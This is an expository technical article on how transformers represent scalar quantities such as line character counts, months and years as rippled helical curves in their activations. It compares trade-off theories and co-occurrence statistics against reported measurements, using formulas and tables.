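# Do rippled codes for numbers in transformers match the trade-off theories that explain them?

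## Scalar quantities as curves in a transformer's activations

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which its layers revise one after another. Predicting the next token often depends on a quantity that isn't written in the text, such as a token's position in the document or the number of characters since the last line break. Researchers who look for such a quantity inside a model often find its values arranged along a curve that bends through several dimensions and oscillates as the value grows. One explanation is that these oscillations are the best compromise between telling values apart, using few dimensions and keeping the value easy to read out. Testing that explanation requires an exact description of the curves and agreed ways of measuring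 them.

### Activations and the residual stream

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model holds at one token and one layer. In a transformer these vectors grow by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as the sum of a token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. For layer l this comes to

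h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where a(l) is the output of the attention heads, which move information between tokens, and m(l) is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map, so it matters whether a weighted sum of coordinates can recover a value. Elhage and colleagues point out that the individual coordinates have no special meaning, since one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. A description of a curve in this space therefore has to use distances, angles and variances, which a rotation does not change.

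### From single tokens to a curve

Take the character count, meaning the number of characters since the last line break, and collect many tokens at which it equals 42. Their activations differ, because the tokens differ in wording, topic and much else. Averaging them removes most of that variation and leaves one vector for the value 42. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, write the step as

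μ(v) = (1/|X(v)|) · Σ h(x), summed over all x in X(v),

where X(v) is the set of prompts that share the value v and h(x) is the activation on prompt x, or a projection of it. Doing this for every count from 1 to 150 gives 150 vectors. Together they make up the scalar code for the count, and joining them in order gives a curve.

The average can mix the effects of different quantities. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot-control models, defines the shape of a quantity more strictly, as the mean activation at each value while every other variable stays fixed. In ordinary text, the other variables cannot all be held fixed. A high character count usually goes with a high number of tokens in the line, so a bend in the averaged curve may come from either quantity.

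Averaging can also flatten a curve. Suppose the model's estimate of the count is normally distributed around the true count with standard deviation s, and some coordinate follows a sine wave of angular frequency ω in that estimate. The averages then follow the same wave, with its height multiplied by exp(−ω²s²/2). Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, measured a root-mean-square error of 5 characters when they decoded the count from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. If all of that error came from the model's estimate, a wave with a period of 75 characters would keep 92% of its height in the averages, and a wave with a period of 15 would keep 11%. Single activations could therefore have fine ripples that hardly show in the mean curve.

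### Three ways to store 150 values

The simplest code is a ray, which stores value v at v steps along one direction. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, imagines a human engineer doing this for token positions by reserving one of the vector's 768 entries for the position. The drawback is that, to keep neighbouring values a fixed distance apart, the vector for 150 has to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale activations before each layer processes them, and as Gurnee and colleagues note, a ray projected onto a sphere covers an angle of at most π, so all the values must fit within that angle.

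At the opposite extreme, each value gets its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. The vectors stay short, but the code needs 150 dimensions. Every pair of values is equally far apart, so 42 is no nearer to 43 than to 140. Gurnee and colleagues add that such a code would not be robust to noise in the estimate.

A curve in a few dimensions lies between the two. The simplest useful case is the helix (x, cos x, sin x), which rises along one axis while circling in the other two. For example, the first coordinate can rise in equal steps from −1 to 1 over the 150 values while the other two trace two full turns of a circle of radius 1.

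Comparing the codes also requires a linear readout, which recovers the value as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. A linear probe is a linear readout fitted by regression. In the table, each code is rescaled so that neighbouring values are one unit apart, then random noise of standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate.

| Code for 150 values | Dimensions | Longest vector, measured from the code's centre | Error of the exact linear readout, in counts |
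|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ray | 1 | 74.5 | σ |
| Helix with two turns | 3 | 16.7 | 6.3σ |
| One direction per value | 150 | 0.7 | 750σ |

Without noise, a linear readout recovers the value exactly from all three codes, so a successful linear probe doesn't show which one a model uses. For the ray and the helix, the readout uses only the first axis. For the perpendicular directions, the weight on each direction grows with the value it represents, and the large weights amplify noise. No code in the table is best on dimensions, length and readout together.

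### Ripple, ringing and the monotone component

A curve's monotone component is the part along a direction in which the coordinate only rises or only falls with the value. In the helix, the first axis carries this component, and the other two coordinates oscillate. A ripple is a bend beyond a straight line or a single loop, and it shows up as an oscillation along some direction. The two-turn helix therefore has a ripple, but a single circle does not. Some other bent codes also lack ripples. In the robot study, a model stores distance to a target along two nearly perpendicular directions, a coarse one for the approach and a fine one for the grasp. Plotted against those directions, the activations trace an L, which has a corner but no oscillation.

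A curve can take several of these shapes within one model. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), the mean activations for character position in the open model Gemma 3 4B form a line compressed at one end in the early layers, form a smooth spiral at layers 18 and 22, and have extra grooves by layer 26, perhaps from higher-frequency waves.

The helix also shows why a strongly curved code can have a near-perfect linear probe. In the worked example, the first axis holds about 25% of the variance of the 150 vectors, and the circle holds the rest. Making the circle ten times wider would cut the first axis's share to about a third of one percent, but the exact readout would not change, because its weights on the circle's coordinates are zero. In practice, Gurnee and colleagues found that a linear probe for the character count reached an R² (the share of the count's variance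 that the probe explains) of 0.985, even though the code needs several dimensions.

The circle improves resolution, meaning how finely one can tell neighbouring values apart given the noise. In the rescaled helix, a readout along the axis alone has an error of 6.3σ counts. Finding the nearest point on the whole curve reduces the error to about σ, as long as the noise is too small to push a point onto the wrong turn. A curve can therefore have good resolution even if it is mediocre for linear readout.

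A ripple appears as ringing in the similarity matrix, the table of inner products or cosines between the vectors for every pair of values. Similarity falls with distance, turns negative, then rises again. The ray and the perpendicular directions show no ringing, since every cosine is 1 for the ray, measured from its origin, and every entry off the diagonal is 0 for perpendicular directions. For the helix, the inner product between value 75, near the middle of the axis, and another value falls from 1 to 0 at a distance of about 19, reaches −1 at about 38, then climbs back to 1 near the ends of the range, a full turn away. When a code has several frequencies, the waves usually line up only partly at intermediate distances, so the later rise is weaker. Gurnee and colleagues saw this weaker rise in the character-count code as two faint bands on either side of the diagonal.

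### Measuring the three quantities

*Dimensionality.* Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Here it subtracts the overall average from the per-value means, then finds perpendicular directions in order of the variance they hold. A curve's dimensionality is the number of these directions needed to reach a stated share of the variance, so it depends on that share. The example helix has components with about 45%, 37% and 18% of the variance, so it has two dimensions at a threshold of 80% and three at 95%. Dimensionality also depends on which vectors are analyzed. Six components held 95% of the variance of Haiku's mean activations for 150 counts, but 82% of the variance of the weights of the probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to recognize each count.

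*Ripple frequency.* The usual tool is a Fourier fit, which describes each coordinate of the curve as a sum of sine and cosine waves. A wave that makes k cycles over the range of values is the k-th harmonic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, applied a Fourier transform to the activations of the open model GPT-J for 360 consecutive whole numbers, averaged the magnitudes over the model's dimensions, and found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. They then used linear regression to fit what they call a generalized helix, in which the activation for the number a is a fixed matrix times the list

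[a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)].

All k frequencies share the one linear term, so the code takes up to 2k + 1 dimensions. Kantamneni and Tegmark connect the period of 10 with the units digit and the period of 2 with whether a number is even. Waves can evidently come from the meaning of the numbers, and a measured frequency does not by itself identify its cause.

Todd and colleagues start with a fixed ideal helix whose points are (cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T), v/T), rotate it to best fit the activations, and report the share of variance it captures. For character counts in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the helix captured 69% of the variance over individual tokens, whereas the top three principal components captured 96.8% of the variance of the mean activations. Part of the gap arises because averaging removes the scatter of single tokens.

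A straight line also has low harmonics, so finding them does not show that a code oscillates. A wave with one cycle over the range accounts for 61% of the variance of a plain ramp, and a wave with two cycles accounts for another 15%. A fit should therefore include a linear term alongside the waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark were wary of low frequencies in general, and kept the period of 100 partly for its size and partly because people write numbers in base ten.

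A single frequency may also describe a real curve badly. Gurnee and colleagues found that Fourier components explained up to 10% less of the variance of the character-count curve than the same number of principal components. They attributed this to dilation, meaning that the features that respond to the count cover wider ranges as the count grows, so the curve turns more slowly towards the end of a long line.

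The size of the monotone component is the largest share of the code's variance that lies along a direction u for which u·μ(v) rises with every step in v. In the example helix, the first axis accounts for 25% of the variance. Tilting u about 9 degrees from that axis towards one of the circle's coordinates raises the share to its maximum of 29%, and u·μ(v) still rises at every step.

Taking the first principal component instead does not work for this helix. Over two turns, the rising coordinate is correlated with the sine wave, so PCA mixes them, and none of the three components is monotone even though the curve has an exactly straight axis. The first component does work for other codes. For the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that it was close to a straight line, but when they extended the range to 360, it jumped at 100, where three-digit numbers begin. A monotone share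 can therefore only be interpreted together with the range of values it was measured over.

### Where rippled codes have turned up

Researchers found one of the earliest examples in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Lukas Finnevden noticed a periodic pattern in the cosine similarities between the model's learned position vectors. Yedidia explained the pattern in 2023 by plotting the vectors in three dimensions, where they form a helix. In vision models, Chris Olah predicted ripples in curve detectors, which are units that respond to a curved edge at a particular orientation, and Liv Gorton then observed these ripples. Researchers reported the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025.

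Yedidia could not say why a helix should suit GPT-2 better than the straight line an engineer would use. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a rippled curve is the optimal trade-off between the number of dimensions a code takes up and how well it separates its values. This claim can be checked, because the limits on a code determine how many dimensions the optimal code has, which frequencies it uses and how large its monotone component is.

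## What the trade-off theories predict

### Vector length and normalization

The argument against a straight code is that noise blurs neighbouring counts unless their vectors lie some distance δ apart, and a ray can keep that distance only with very long vectors. Gurnee and colleagues note that vectors along a curve in several dimensions can have similar lengths and still lie well apart.

The argument gives thresholds for R, the greatest length a vector may have, measured from the centre of the code. The 150 values make a path of 149 steps, about 149δ long, where δ is the spacing between neighbours. A straight path fits only if R is at least 74.5δ. A half circle fits down to R = 47δ, and a full circle down to about 24δ. Below that, a curve whose vectors all have length R must go round more than once, and it can avoid running over itself only by weaving into a third dimension. A ripple should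 therefore appear once R falls below about 24δ.

Normalization, the rescaling of activations before each layer, also confines a line to half a turn, with its points unevenly spaced. If the line passes the origin at distance h, the point at distance t along it appears at the angle arctan(t/h), so the steps between points shrink towards both ends. With the best choice of h, the smallest step for 150 values is only 0.39 degrees. The same values spaced evenly round a circle are 2.4 degrees apart, about six times as far.

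How much this matters depends on what else the activation holds, because h is in effect the length of everything except the count. If h is much larger than the length of the part that stores the count, the line spans a small angle, rescaling hardly distorts it, and the limit on R matters more than the half-turn. Either way, the argument explains why one dimension is too few for many finely spaced values, but it doesn't determine the number of dimensions or the ripple frequency. Gurnee and colleagues use it, though, to explain why the number of characters left in the line of text, which has a smaller range, takes up a smaller subspace.

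### From a target similarity to ringing

A separate argument about similarity does give frequencies. Gurnee and colleagues start from a pattern that might be useful to a model, in which each value's vector is similar to those of nearby values and perpendicular to all the others. They put the values on a circle, with 150 next to 1, so that no value is at an end. Vectors in 150 dimensions can have this pattern exactly, and they derive the closest match in k dimensions.

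The wanted cosines form a 150-by-150 matrix X. Each entry is f(d), where d is the distance between two values around the circle and f is a narrow hump. The eigenvectors of a matrix are the directions that it only stretches, and the eigenvalues are the stretching factors. The eigenvectors of X are a constant vector, plus a cosine and a sine wave for each whole number j of cycles around the circle. The eigenvalue for j cycles is the Fourier coefficient of f at that frequency, which measures how much of that wave the hump contains. Keeping only the k largest eigenvalues gives the k-dimensional code whose similarities are closest to X in squared error, summed over all pairs.

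The coefficients of a smooth hump shrink as the frequency rises, so the slowest waves survive. With k = 5, these are the constant, the pair with one cycle and the pair with two. As the hump narrows, their weights become equal, and the cosine between two values at distance d becomes

S(d) = [1 + 2 cos(2πd/150) + 2 cos(4πd/150)] / 5.

The similarity starts at 1 and reaches 0 at a distance of 30. It falls to −0.25 near 43, returns to 0 at 60 and climbs to +0.20 at 75, the far side of the circle. The pair of waves with two cycles causes both the ripple and the rise after the minimum.

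For any odd k, the formula is S(d) = sin(kπd/150) / (k sin(πd/150)). Its first zero is at 150/k, and its fastest wave makes (k − 1)/2 cycles. With k = 3, the code is a single circle in a plane that does not pass through the origin, and its similarity falls steadily to −0.33 at the far side, so ringing on a circle needs at least five dimensions. With k = 7, the first zero is at a distance of about 21 and the fastest wave makes three cycles.

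PCA doesn't count one of these dimensions. The constant wave gives every value the same coordinate, and PCA subtracts the overall average, so the five-dimensional code appears four-dimensional. The subtraction also changes the similarities to [cos(2πd/150) + cos(4πd/150)]/2. They cross zero at d = 25, fall to −0.56 near d = 43 and rise only to 0 at the far side. Anyone comparing measured cosines with this prediction has to state whether the vectors were raw or centred.

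The code rings less when the hump is wider. Suppose the target is bell-shaped, f(d) = exp(−d²/2w²), and the code keeps five dimensions. At w = 6 characters, the lowest similarity is −0.22 and the far side reaches +0.18, close to the equal-weight case. At w = 20, the similarity never drops below zero and the far side is at 0.03. A broad hump contains little of the faster waves, so truncation removes almost nothing and leaves no ringing. Ringing also fades once k is large enough, because the omitted waves are then weak. With w = 6 and 21 dimensions, their weights are all below 3% of the largest.

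The hump's width also determines how many dimensions the code would use if their number were not limited. The waves needed to capture 95% of the centred variance span 16 dimensions at w = 6 and six at w = 14. This number grows roughly in proportion to the range divided by the width.

The argument implies that the code has no monotone component. On a circle every coordinate returns to its starting point, so no combination of a few slow waves keeps rising from 1 to 150. The result is nearly the same on an interval. If only immediate neighbours are similar, the eigenvectors are sine waves with 1, 2, 3 and more half-cycles. They are all close to zero at both ends, so sums of a few of them are too.

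The first two harmonics account for 76% of a steady ramp's variance and a third adds only 7 percentage points, so a linear probe on a noiseless code made of those three sine and cosine pairs can reach an R² of at most 0.83. A purely periodic code would need about 40 harmonics to reach the 0.985 that Gurnee and colleagues measured. Their probe read the whole residual stream, so the remaining accuracy may come from directions outside the six that hold 95% of the variance of the mean activations. It may also come from a component that rises with the count, which the similarity argument doesn't produce.

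### Best in squared error, for an assumed target

Gurnee and colleagues describe the truncation as the best k-dimensional approximation "in an L^2 sense", meaning that it minimizes squared error. This is correct but narrower than their conclusion that counting curves result from an optimal trade-off between capacity and resolution, because the derivation takes the target similarity and the number of dimensions as given.

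The target of zero cosine between distant values is open to question. Squared error penalizes a cosine of −0.25 as heavily as one of +0.25, but −0.25 makes the two values easier to tell apart because it puts them further from each other. An objective that penalized only cosines above the target could favour a different code.

The preference for slow waves also depends on the target, which makes neighbouring values similar. If each value resembled only itself, all 150 eigenvalues would be equal, and waves with 20 and 31 cycles would match X as well as waves with one and two. Even the best match may be poor. For w = 6, the five-dimensional code reproduces 63% of the target's summed squared entries, and reaching 89% takes nine dimensions.

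A model's training loss weighs errors differently again. It depends on how well the model predicts the next token, and in line breaking the right prediction depends on whether the next word fits. Mistaking 20 characters for 25 in a line of 100 may not affect the prediction, but an error of the same size near the end of the line can. The truncation, by contrast, counts every pair of values equally. To show that a rippled code is optimal for the training loss, one would have to compare the loss it gives with the loss from other codes with the same dimensions and vector lengths.

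### Small errors and wrong turns

Communication engineers have studied a version of this trade-off that does measure errors in the value itself. A sender with limited power encodes one number as several signal amplitudes, and a receiver estimates the number from the noisy signal. The possible signals form a curve, as the vectors of a scalar code do, and the power limit corresponds to a limit on vector length.

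In this setting, Floor and Ramstad (2009), in *Shannon-Kotel'nikov Mappings for Analog Point-to-Point Communications*, divide the error into two parts. Weak noise moves the received point slightly along the curve, and stretching the curve reduces the resulting error. Bending the curve without stretching it doesn't change this error. But the power limit confines the curve to a ball, so a longer curve has to fold. If two folds are too close, noise can move the point from one to the other, and the decoded value is then far off. Floor and Ramstad call these anomalous errors, and a straight line never produces them. Neuroscientists make the same distinction for codes in populations of neurons, and *Are single-peaked tuning curves tuned for speed rather than accuracy?* calls the two kinds local and catastrophic errors. On this account, ripples help only by fitting a longer curve into a limited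 space.

In *Curves on Flat Tori and Analog Source-Channel Codes*, Campello, Torezzan and Costa (2013) give σ²/L² as the smallest mean squared error under weak noise, for values spread evenly over a range of length 1. Here L is the length of the curve and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. They bound the chance of a jump, which causes a large error, by the probability that normally distributed noise exceeds the radius of the thickest tube that fits around the curve without touching itself.

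A helix shows both effects. Let x run from −1 to 1 and let the curve be (a x, b cos ωx, b sin ωx), with a²/3 + b² = 1. This constraint keeps the average squared length of the vectors at 1 for any split between the axis and the circle. A pure ray, with a² = 3 and b = 0, moves 1.73 per unit of x. With a² = 1.5, b² = 0.5 and two turns (ω = 2π), the helix moves √(a² + b²ω²) = 4.61 per unit of x, so a decoder that finds the nearest point on the curve makes small errors 2.7 times smaller than on the ray. The helix moves 1.22 per unit of x along its axis, so an exact linear readout from the axis has errors 1.4 times larger than on the ray. Neighbouring turns also lie 1.22 apart along the axis, and more turns bring them closer.

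The table gives the approximate root-mean-square error, in counts, for 150 values. Noise is measured as the standard deviation per coordinate, for vectors with a root-mean-square length of 1. The nearest-point entries combine the small errors with the chance that noise moves a vector more than half the distance to the next turn, and they are least accurate at the highest noise.

| Code and readout | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
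|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, linear readout | 2.2 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Helix, linear readout from the axis | 3.0 | 6.1 | 12 |
| Helix with 1 turn, nearest point | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Helix with 2 turns, nearest point | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Helix with 3 turns, nearest point | 0.5 | 1.1 | 8.6 |
| Helix with 4 turns, nearest point | 0.4 | 1.8 | 12 |
| Helix with 6 turns, nearest point | 0.3 | 4.6 | 14 |

The best helix in the table has six turns at the lowest noise, three at the middle level and two at the highest. The best ripple frequency therefore falls roughly in inverse proportion to the noise. If the noise is high enough, a straight line does as well as any curve, as Floor and Ramstad also note.

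The noise in this calculation disturbs the activation after the model has estimated the count. If the estimate itself is off by five characters, the activation sits at the wrong place on the curve, and changing the curve's shape cannot correct it. A model that makes such errors gains little from a code that separates single characters. The similarity argument can include this uncertainty through the width of the hump. In the helix, the uncertainty sets a minimum for the total error.

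The same calculation predicts the size of the monotone component. Let q be the share of the variance on the axis, so that a² = 3q and b² = 1 − q, and suppose the noise requires neighbouring turns to stay a distance s apart. The spacing is 2πa/ω, which fixes ω at 2πa/s. The squared speed of the curve is then

3q + 12π²q(1 − q)/s².

When s is small, the second term dominates, and it is largest at q = 1/2. So the best three-dimensional helix keeps close to half its variance on the axis at any noise level low enough for several turns. This holds even if nothing reads the value linearly, because the axis keeps the turns apart. In the example with two turns, the axis holds exactly half the variance, and the best monotone direction, tilted 15 degrees from the axis, holds 55%.

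With more dimensions, a second circle with a different frequency can also keep the turns of the first apart, and the monotone share can then fall, even to zero. Campello and colleagues study curves on several circles at once. Each circle uses two dimensions, and together the circles form a torus. The truncated code from the similarity argument also has this form, apart from its constant direction.

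Extra dimensions help most when the noise is low. For a straight line, the mean squared error is inversely proportional to the power, meaning the permitted squared length of the vectors. For curves on a single torus in six dimensions, the error can fall as the inverse cube of the power. Campello and colleagues prove that curves spread over many tori can come arbitrarily close to its inverse fifth power, though the proof shows only that such curves exist.

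The two arguments predict different frequencies. With three pairs of waves, the similarity argument gives 1, 2 and 3 cycles. In Campello and colleagues' simulations, the six-dimensional curves make 1, 2 and 198 turns round their three circles in one case, and 1, 4 and 34 turns on each of six tori that split the range between them in another. Smaller differences in frequency also affect accuracy. For 150 values on a circle and a noise level of 0.1, three equal circles with 1, 2 and 3 turns give an error of about 1.1 counts. With 1, 3 and 7 turns, the error drops to about 0.5, because the curve is twice as long and its folds are still far enough apart. At a noise level of 0.2, the order reverses because points are mistaken for points on the wrong turn of the curve. The slowest frequencies are better only if the noise is high enough.

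The resolution argument also implies that more common values should get more of the curve's length. Campello and colleagues give the standard rule, in which the curve's speed is proportional to the cube root of each value's frequency, so a count that occurs an eighth as often as another should get half the speed. If long lines are rarer in the training text, this would stretch the ripples at high counts, in the direction of the dilation that Gurnee and colleagues observed. Their Fourier construction does not account for this stretching, because similarity in it depends only on distance.

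### What a linear readout needs

The helix has an exact linear readout at any number of turns, but that doesn't determine how many dimensions the readout needs when activations scatter. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (Slatton, Chou and Chung, 2026) addresses that question. It treats the activations that share a value as a cloud, and defines regression capacity as the largest number of values per dimension for which some weighted sum still recovers the value of every activation within a set tolerance.

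For spherical clouds in a very large space, they find that capacity depends on three quantities: the tolerance relative to the spread of the values, the radius of the clouds relative to the length of the vectors to their centres, and the number of dimensions each cloud extends through. Capacity rises with the tolerance and falls as either of the other two rises. For character counts, this suggests that pressure for linear readout should shrink the scatter of activations at each count.

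The formula can't predict ripples because its cloud centres are at random positions, which discards the order of the values. With a tolerance of zero, capacity is one value per dimension. Allowing errors as large as the standard deviation of the values raises capacity only to about 1.85 values per dimension. Counts from 1 to 150 would then still need about 81 dimensions, with errors of 43 characters. A straight line stores the same counts exactly in one dimension.

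Slatton and colleagues also give a version for measured data that keeps the real arrangement of the activations. It projects them onto random subspaces and finds the smallest number of dimensions in which a linear readout still exists at least half the time. In recordings from the macaque visual system, the number for object size and position fell from the raw image pixels to area V4 and again to area IT. With no scatter and a small tolerance, the method would give 1 for a ray, 3 for a helix and about 150 for perpendicular directions. Each further pair of waves would add two. Pressure for linear readout therefore works against extra ripples, even when their coordinates don't disturb the exact readout.

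### The predictions side by side

In the table, "stated" marks claims by Gurnee and colleagues, mostly about a simulation in which points on a sphere attract their neighbours and repel the rest. "Derived" marks consequences of the formulas above.

| Change | Ripple | Dimensionality | Monotone share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity reaches fewer neighbours | More curvature and more ringing (stated) | Rises roughly as range divided by width, if nothing caps it (derived) | Zero at any width in the similarity argument (derived) |
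| More noise in the activations | Fewer turns, roughly in inverse proportion (derived) | Falls to one when a straight line becomes best (derived) | About half for a helix, then all of it for the line (derived) |
| More values, with the same spacing and vector length | More curvature (stated) | Larger subspace (stated) | Stays near half for a helix with several turns (derived) |
| More dimensions available | More curvature and more ringing (stated), until the target fits (derived) | About two dimensions per extra cycle (derived) | Can fall from half towards zero (derived) |
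| Greater need for linear readout | Smaller waves (derived) | Fewer dimensions (derived) | Above half for a helix (derived) |

Both arguments predict the same direction for several entries, so those entries do little to distinguish them. For example, more ripples over a longer range would fit either argument. The frequencies and the monotone share are better tests. A code with consecutive harmonics and no rising component fits the similarity argument, whereas the resolution argument allows gaps between the frequencies and, in three dimensions, puts about half the variance in the rising component.

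The resolution argument also needs a measurement of the noise, because the best frequency depends on it. The scatter of single activations around the mean curve gives an upper estimate, because it also includes errors in the model's count and other information that a later layer can ignore. If the noise left after removing these were about a tenth of the length of the count's part of the activation, a code with only harmonics 1, 2 and 3 would fall short of the optimum for telling counts apart, unless some other constraint favoured slow waves. The need to shift a count by a linear map cannot explain a preference for the slowest waves, because circles of any frequency allow such shifts.

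## Text statistics and PCA as explanations that need no trade-off

The similarity argument assumes a target in which each value's vector resembles those of its neighbours. Ordinary text may produce this pattern by itself, because words for nearby values tend to appear close together. For example, a passage that mentions 1914 is more likely to mention 1916 than 1816. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives rippled codes from this regularity without limiting the number of dimensions.

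### From word counts to inner products

The derivation concerns word embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector that an algorithm learns from the words appearing near it. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear within a few words of each other, and let P_i be the overall frequency of word i. Karkada and colleagues measure how far a pair departs from chance with

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)].

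M is 0 when two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and about 0.67 when they appear together twice as often as that. It lies between −2 and 2. For moderate departures from chance, it is close to the logarithm of P_ij/(P_i P_j), known as pointwise mutual information.

Karkada and three co-authors showed in 2025 that word2vec, a standard algorithm for learning embeddings, approximately finds the vectors whose inner products best match M in squared error. One can build these vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M, scaling each by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue. If the vectors have enough dimensions and M has no negative eigenvalues, the inner product of two word vectors equals their entry in M, so the vectors reproduce whatever pattern the counts contain.

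Real text breaks one of these conditions. In Wikipedia, M has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues say this is why their theory usually gets the overall size of the curves wrong, although it appears to predict the frequencies and relative heights of the waves correctly.

If M for a pair of months depends only on how many months lie between them, each row of the month-by-month table is the row above it shifted by one place. The target matrix in the truncation argument has the same structure, so the table's eigenvectors are again sines and cosines. But this table comes from word counts rather than being chosen as a target, and the vectors keep every wave.

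### Waves on a circle and on a line

Karkada and colleagues give the values positions x from −1 to 1. They found that M falls off roughly exponentially with distance, as exp(−|Δx|/σ), where σ is the reach of the co-occurrence. For months, they add up the contributions of successive years, because a mention of April may go with the January before it or the one after. In PCA coordinates, and up to a common factor, the vector at x is then

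[a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, a₃ cos 3πx, …],

with aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)) and kₙ = πn.

The height aₙ varies little among waves much longer than the reach. For much shorter waves, the variance falls as the inverse square of the frequency but never reaches zero, so a code with unlimited dimensions has ripples at every frequency that the number of values allows. If the reach is a quarter of the range (σ = 0.5), the first four pairs of waves hold 54%, 17%, 8% and 5% of the variance.

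This does not produce ringing in the full code, where similarity falls steadily from one value to the far side of the circle. Keeping only the first two pairs produces a slight rise. For 150 values and the same reach, the centred similarity falls to a minimum of −0.54 at a distance of 59 and recovers only to −0.52 at 75, whereas equal weights on the two pairs bring it back to 0. Strong ringing therefore requires both truncation and waves of similar strength, which an exponential fall-off does not give.

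Years have a beginning and an end, so the table no longer wraps around. The eigenvectors are still sinusoids because of a property specific to the exponential. Subtracting σ² times the second derivative of exp(−|x|/σ) from the function itself gives zero everywhere except at x = 0. An eigenvector φ must therefore satisfy φ'' = −k²φ, apart from a constant that centring introduces, and only sine and cosine waves do. The conditions at the two ends fix the frequencies, which satisfy tan k = −σk for sine waves and tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²) for cosine waves. The heights follow the same formula as before, but the waves no longer make a whole number of cycles.

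The slowest wave is a sine that makes between half a cycle and one full cycle over the range, so it is nearly but not always monotone. At σ = 0.5 it rises until 84% of the way through the range, then loses a quarter of its height. Another direction, which mixes in some of the faster waves, never falls and holds almost as much variance. The table below gives the share of variance in each direction, calculated from the formulas. Its last column gives the R² of a linear readout from the slowest wave alone, without noise.

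| Reach, as a share of the range | Cycles in the slowest wave | Variance in the slowest wave | Largest share in a direction that never falls | R² from the slowest wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 10% | about 10% | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0.73 | 35% | about a third | 0.92 |
| 100% | 0.58 | 52% | 52% | 0.97 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 61% | 61% | 0.99 |

The similarity argument gives a monotone share of zero, and the resolution argument gives about half for a helix with several turns. Here the share can take any value up to 61%, depending on how far the co-occurrence reaches. A measured share of a half would therefore not distinguish the helix from an open-ended code with a long reach. The number of cycles in the other directions would distinguish them, because the helix has one frequency and the open-ended code has many.

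### Tests on months and years

Karkada and colleagues computed M from the November 2023 version of English Wikipedia, using 2.72 billion words and a vocabulary of 25,000. The table for months had the shifted-row pattern, and the exponential fitted well except for the entries that pair a month with itself. That exception should matter little, because adding a constant along the diagonal raises every eigenvalue equally and doesn't change their order. For the table of years, they had to shift the exponential by a constant before fitting it.

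The word vectors for months lay on a circle, and those for the years 1700 to 2020 lay on an open curve. Plotting two components against each other gave Lissajous curves, the shapes you get by plotting one sine wave against another of a different frequency. The amplitudes and frequencies followed the formulas. Treating each date, such as January 1, as a single word gave the same kind of curves for all 365 days.

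Researchers ran prompts such as "The month of the year is January" through the transformer Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, and took the activation at the last token. The activations' curves matched those of the word vectors. In three dimensions, the months form a saddle because the third component makes two cycles a year. In this account, a ripple is a harmonic above the slowest pair of components.

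The departures from the formulas have identifiable causes. The word "May" also expresses possibility, so its fixed vector sits away from the circle, and the researchers left it out when they computed the components. Gemma also misplaced May when given only the month name, but when the month appeared in a sentence, the distortion faded in later layers. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that distance in time is no longer the only factor. A theory based on counts should predict such kinks, whereas a rule that spaces values for best resolution would predict one in the 1940s only if those years were unusually common.

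The theory also explains why a linear probe can recover a date from a curved code: the code's slow waves can be combined to approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for values on a circle, the unexplained share of the variance is at most about 6/(π²R) with R pairs of waves, so doubling the number of waves roughly halves that limit. They fitted probes to the word vectors of 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020 and tested them on the other years. The training error fell at about the predicted rate as they added components.

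For values with two ends, the formulas above allow a much faster fall. At σ = 0.5, the first component gives an R² of 0.92, the first three give 0.98 and the first five 0.99. The probe R² of 0.985 for character counts therefore counts against the circular version of the similarity argument, but not against smooth codes in general.

The word-count theory does not extend directly to character counts, even though Karkada and colleagues cite the line-break curve as a motivating example. No word stands for "42 characters since the last line break", so there are no words for nearby counts that could co-occur more often than words for distant ones. A similar argument would need some other statistic that varies smoothly with the count.

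### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

If the circle of months came only from how often months appear together, removing that information should destroy the circle. Karkada and colleagues describe a test as deleting all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the procedure in their appendix is simpler. They set each month-month entry of M to zero, the value for unrelated words, and left the text and the rest of the 25,000-by-25,000 table unchanged.

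Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order. Their inner products closely approximated the original month-month entries, which the algorithm never received. If M had no negative eigenvalues, full-size vectors would instead reproduce the zeros exactly. In this experiment, limiting the dimensions restored the pattern rather than distorting it.

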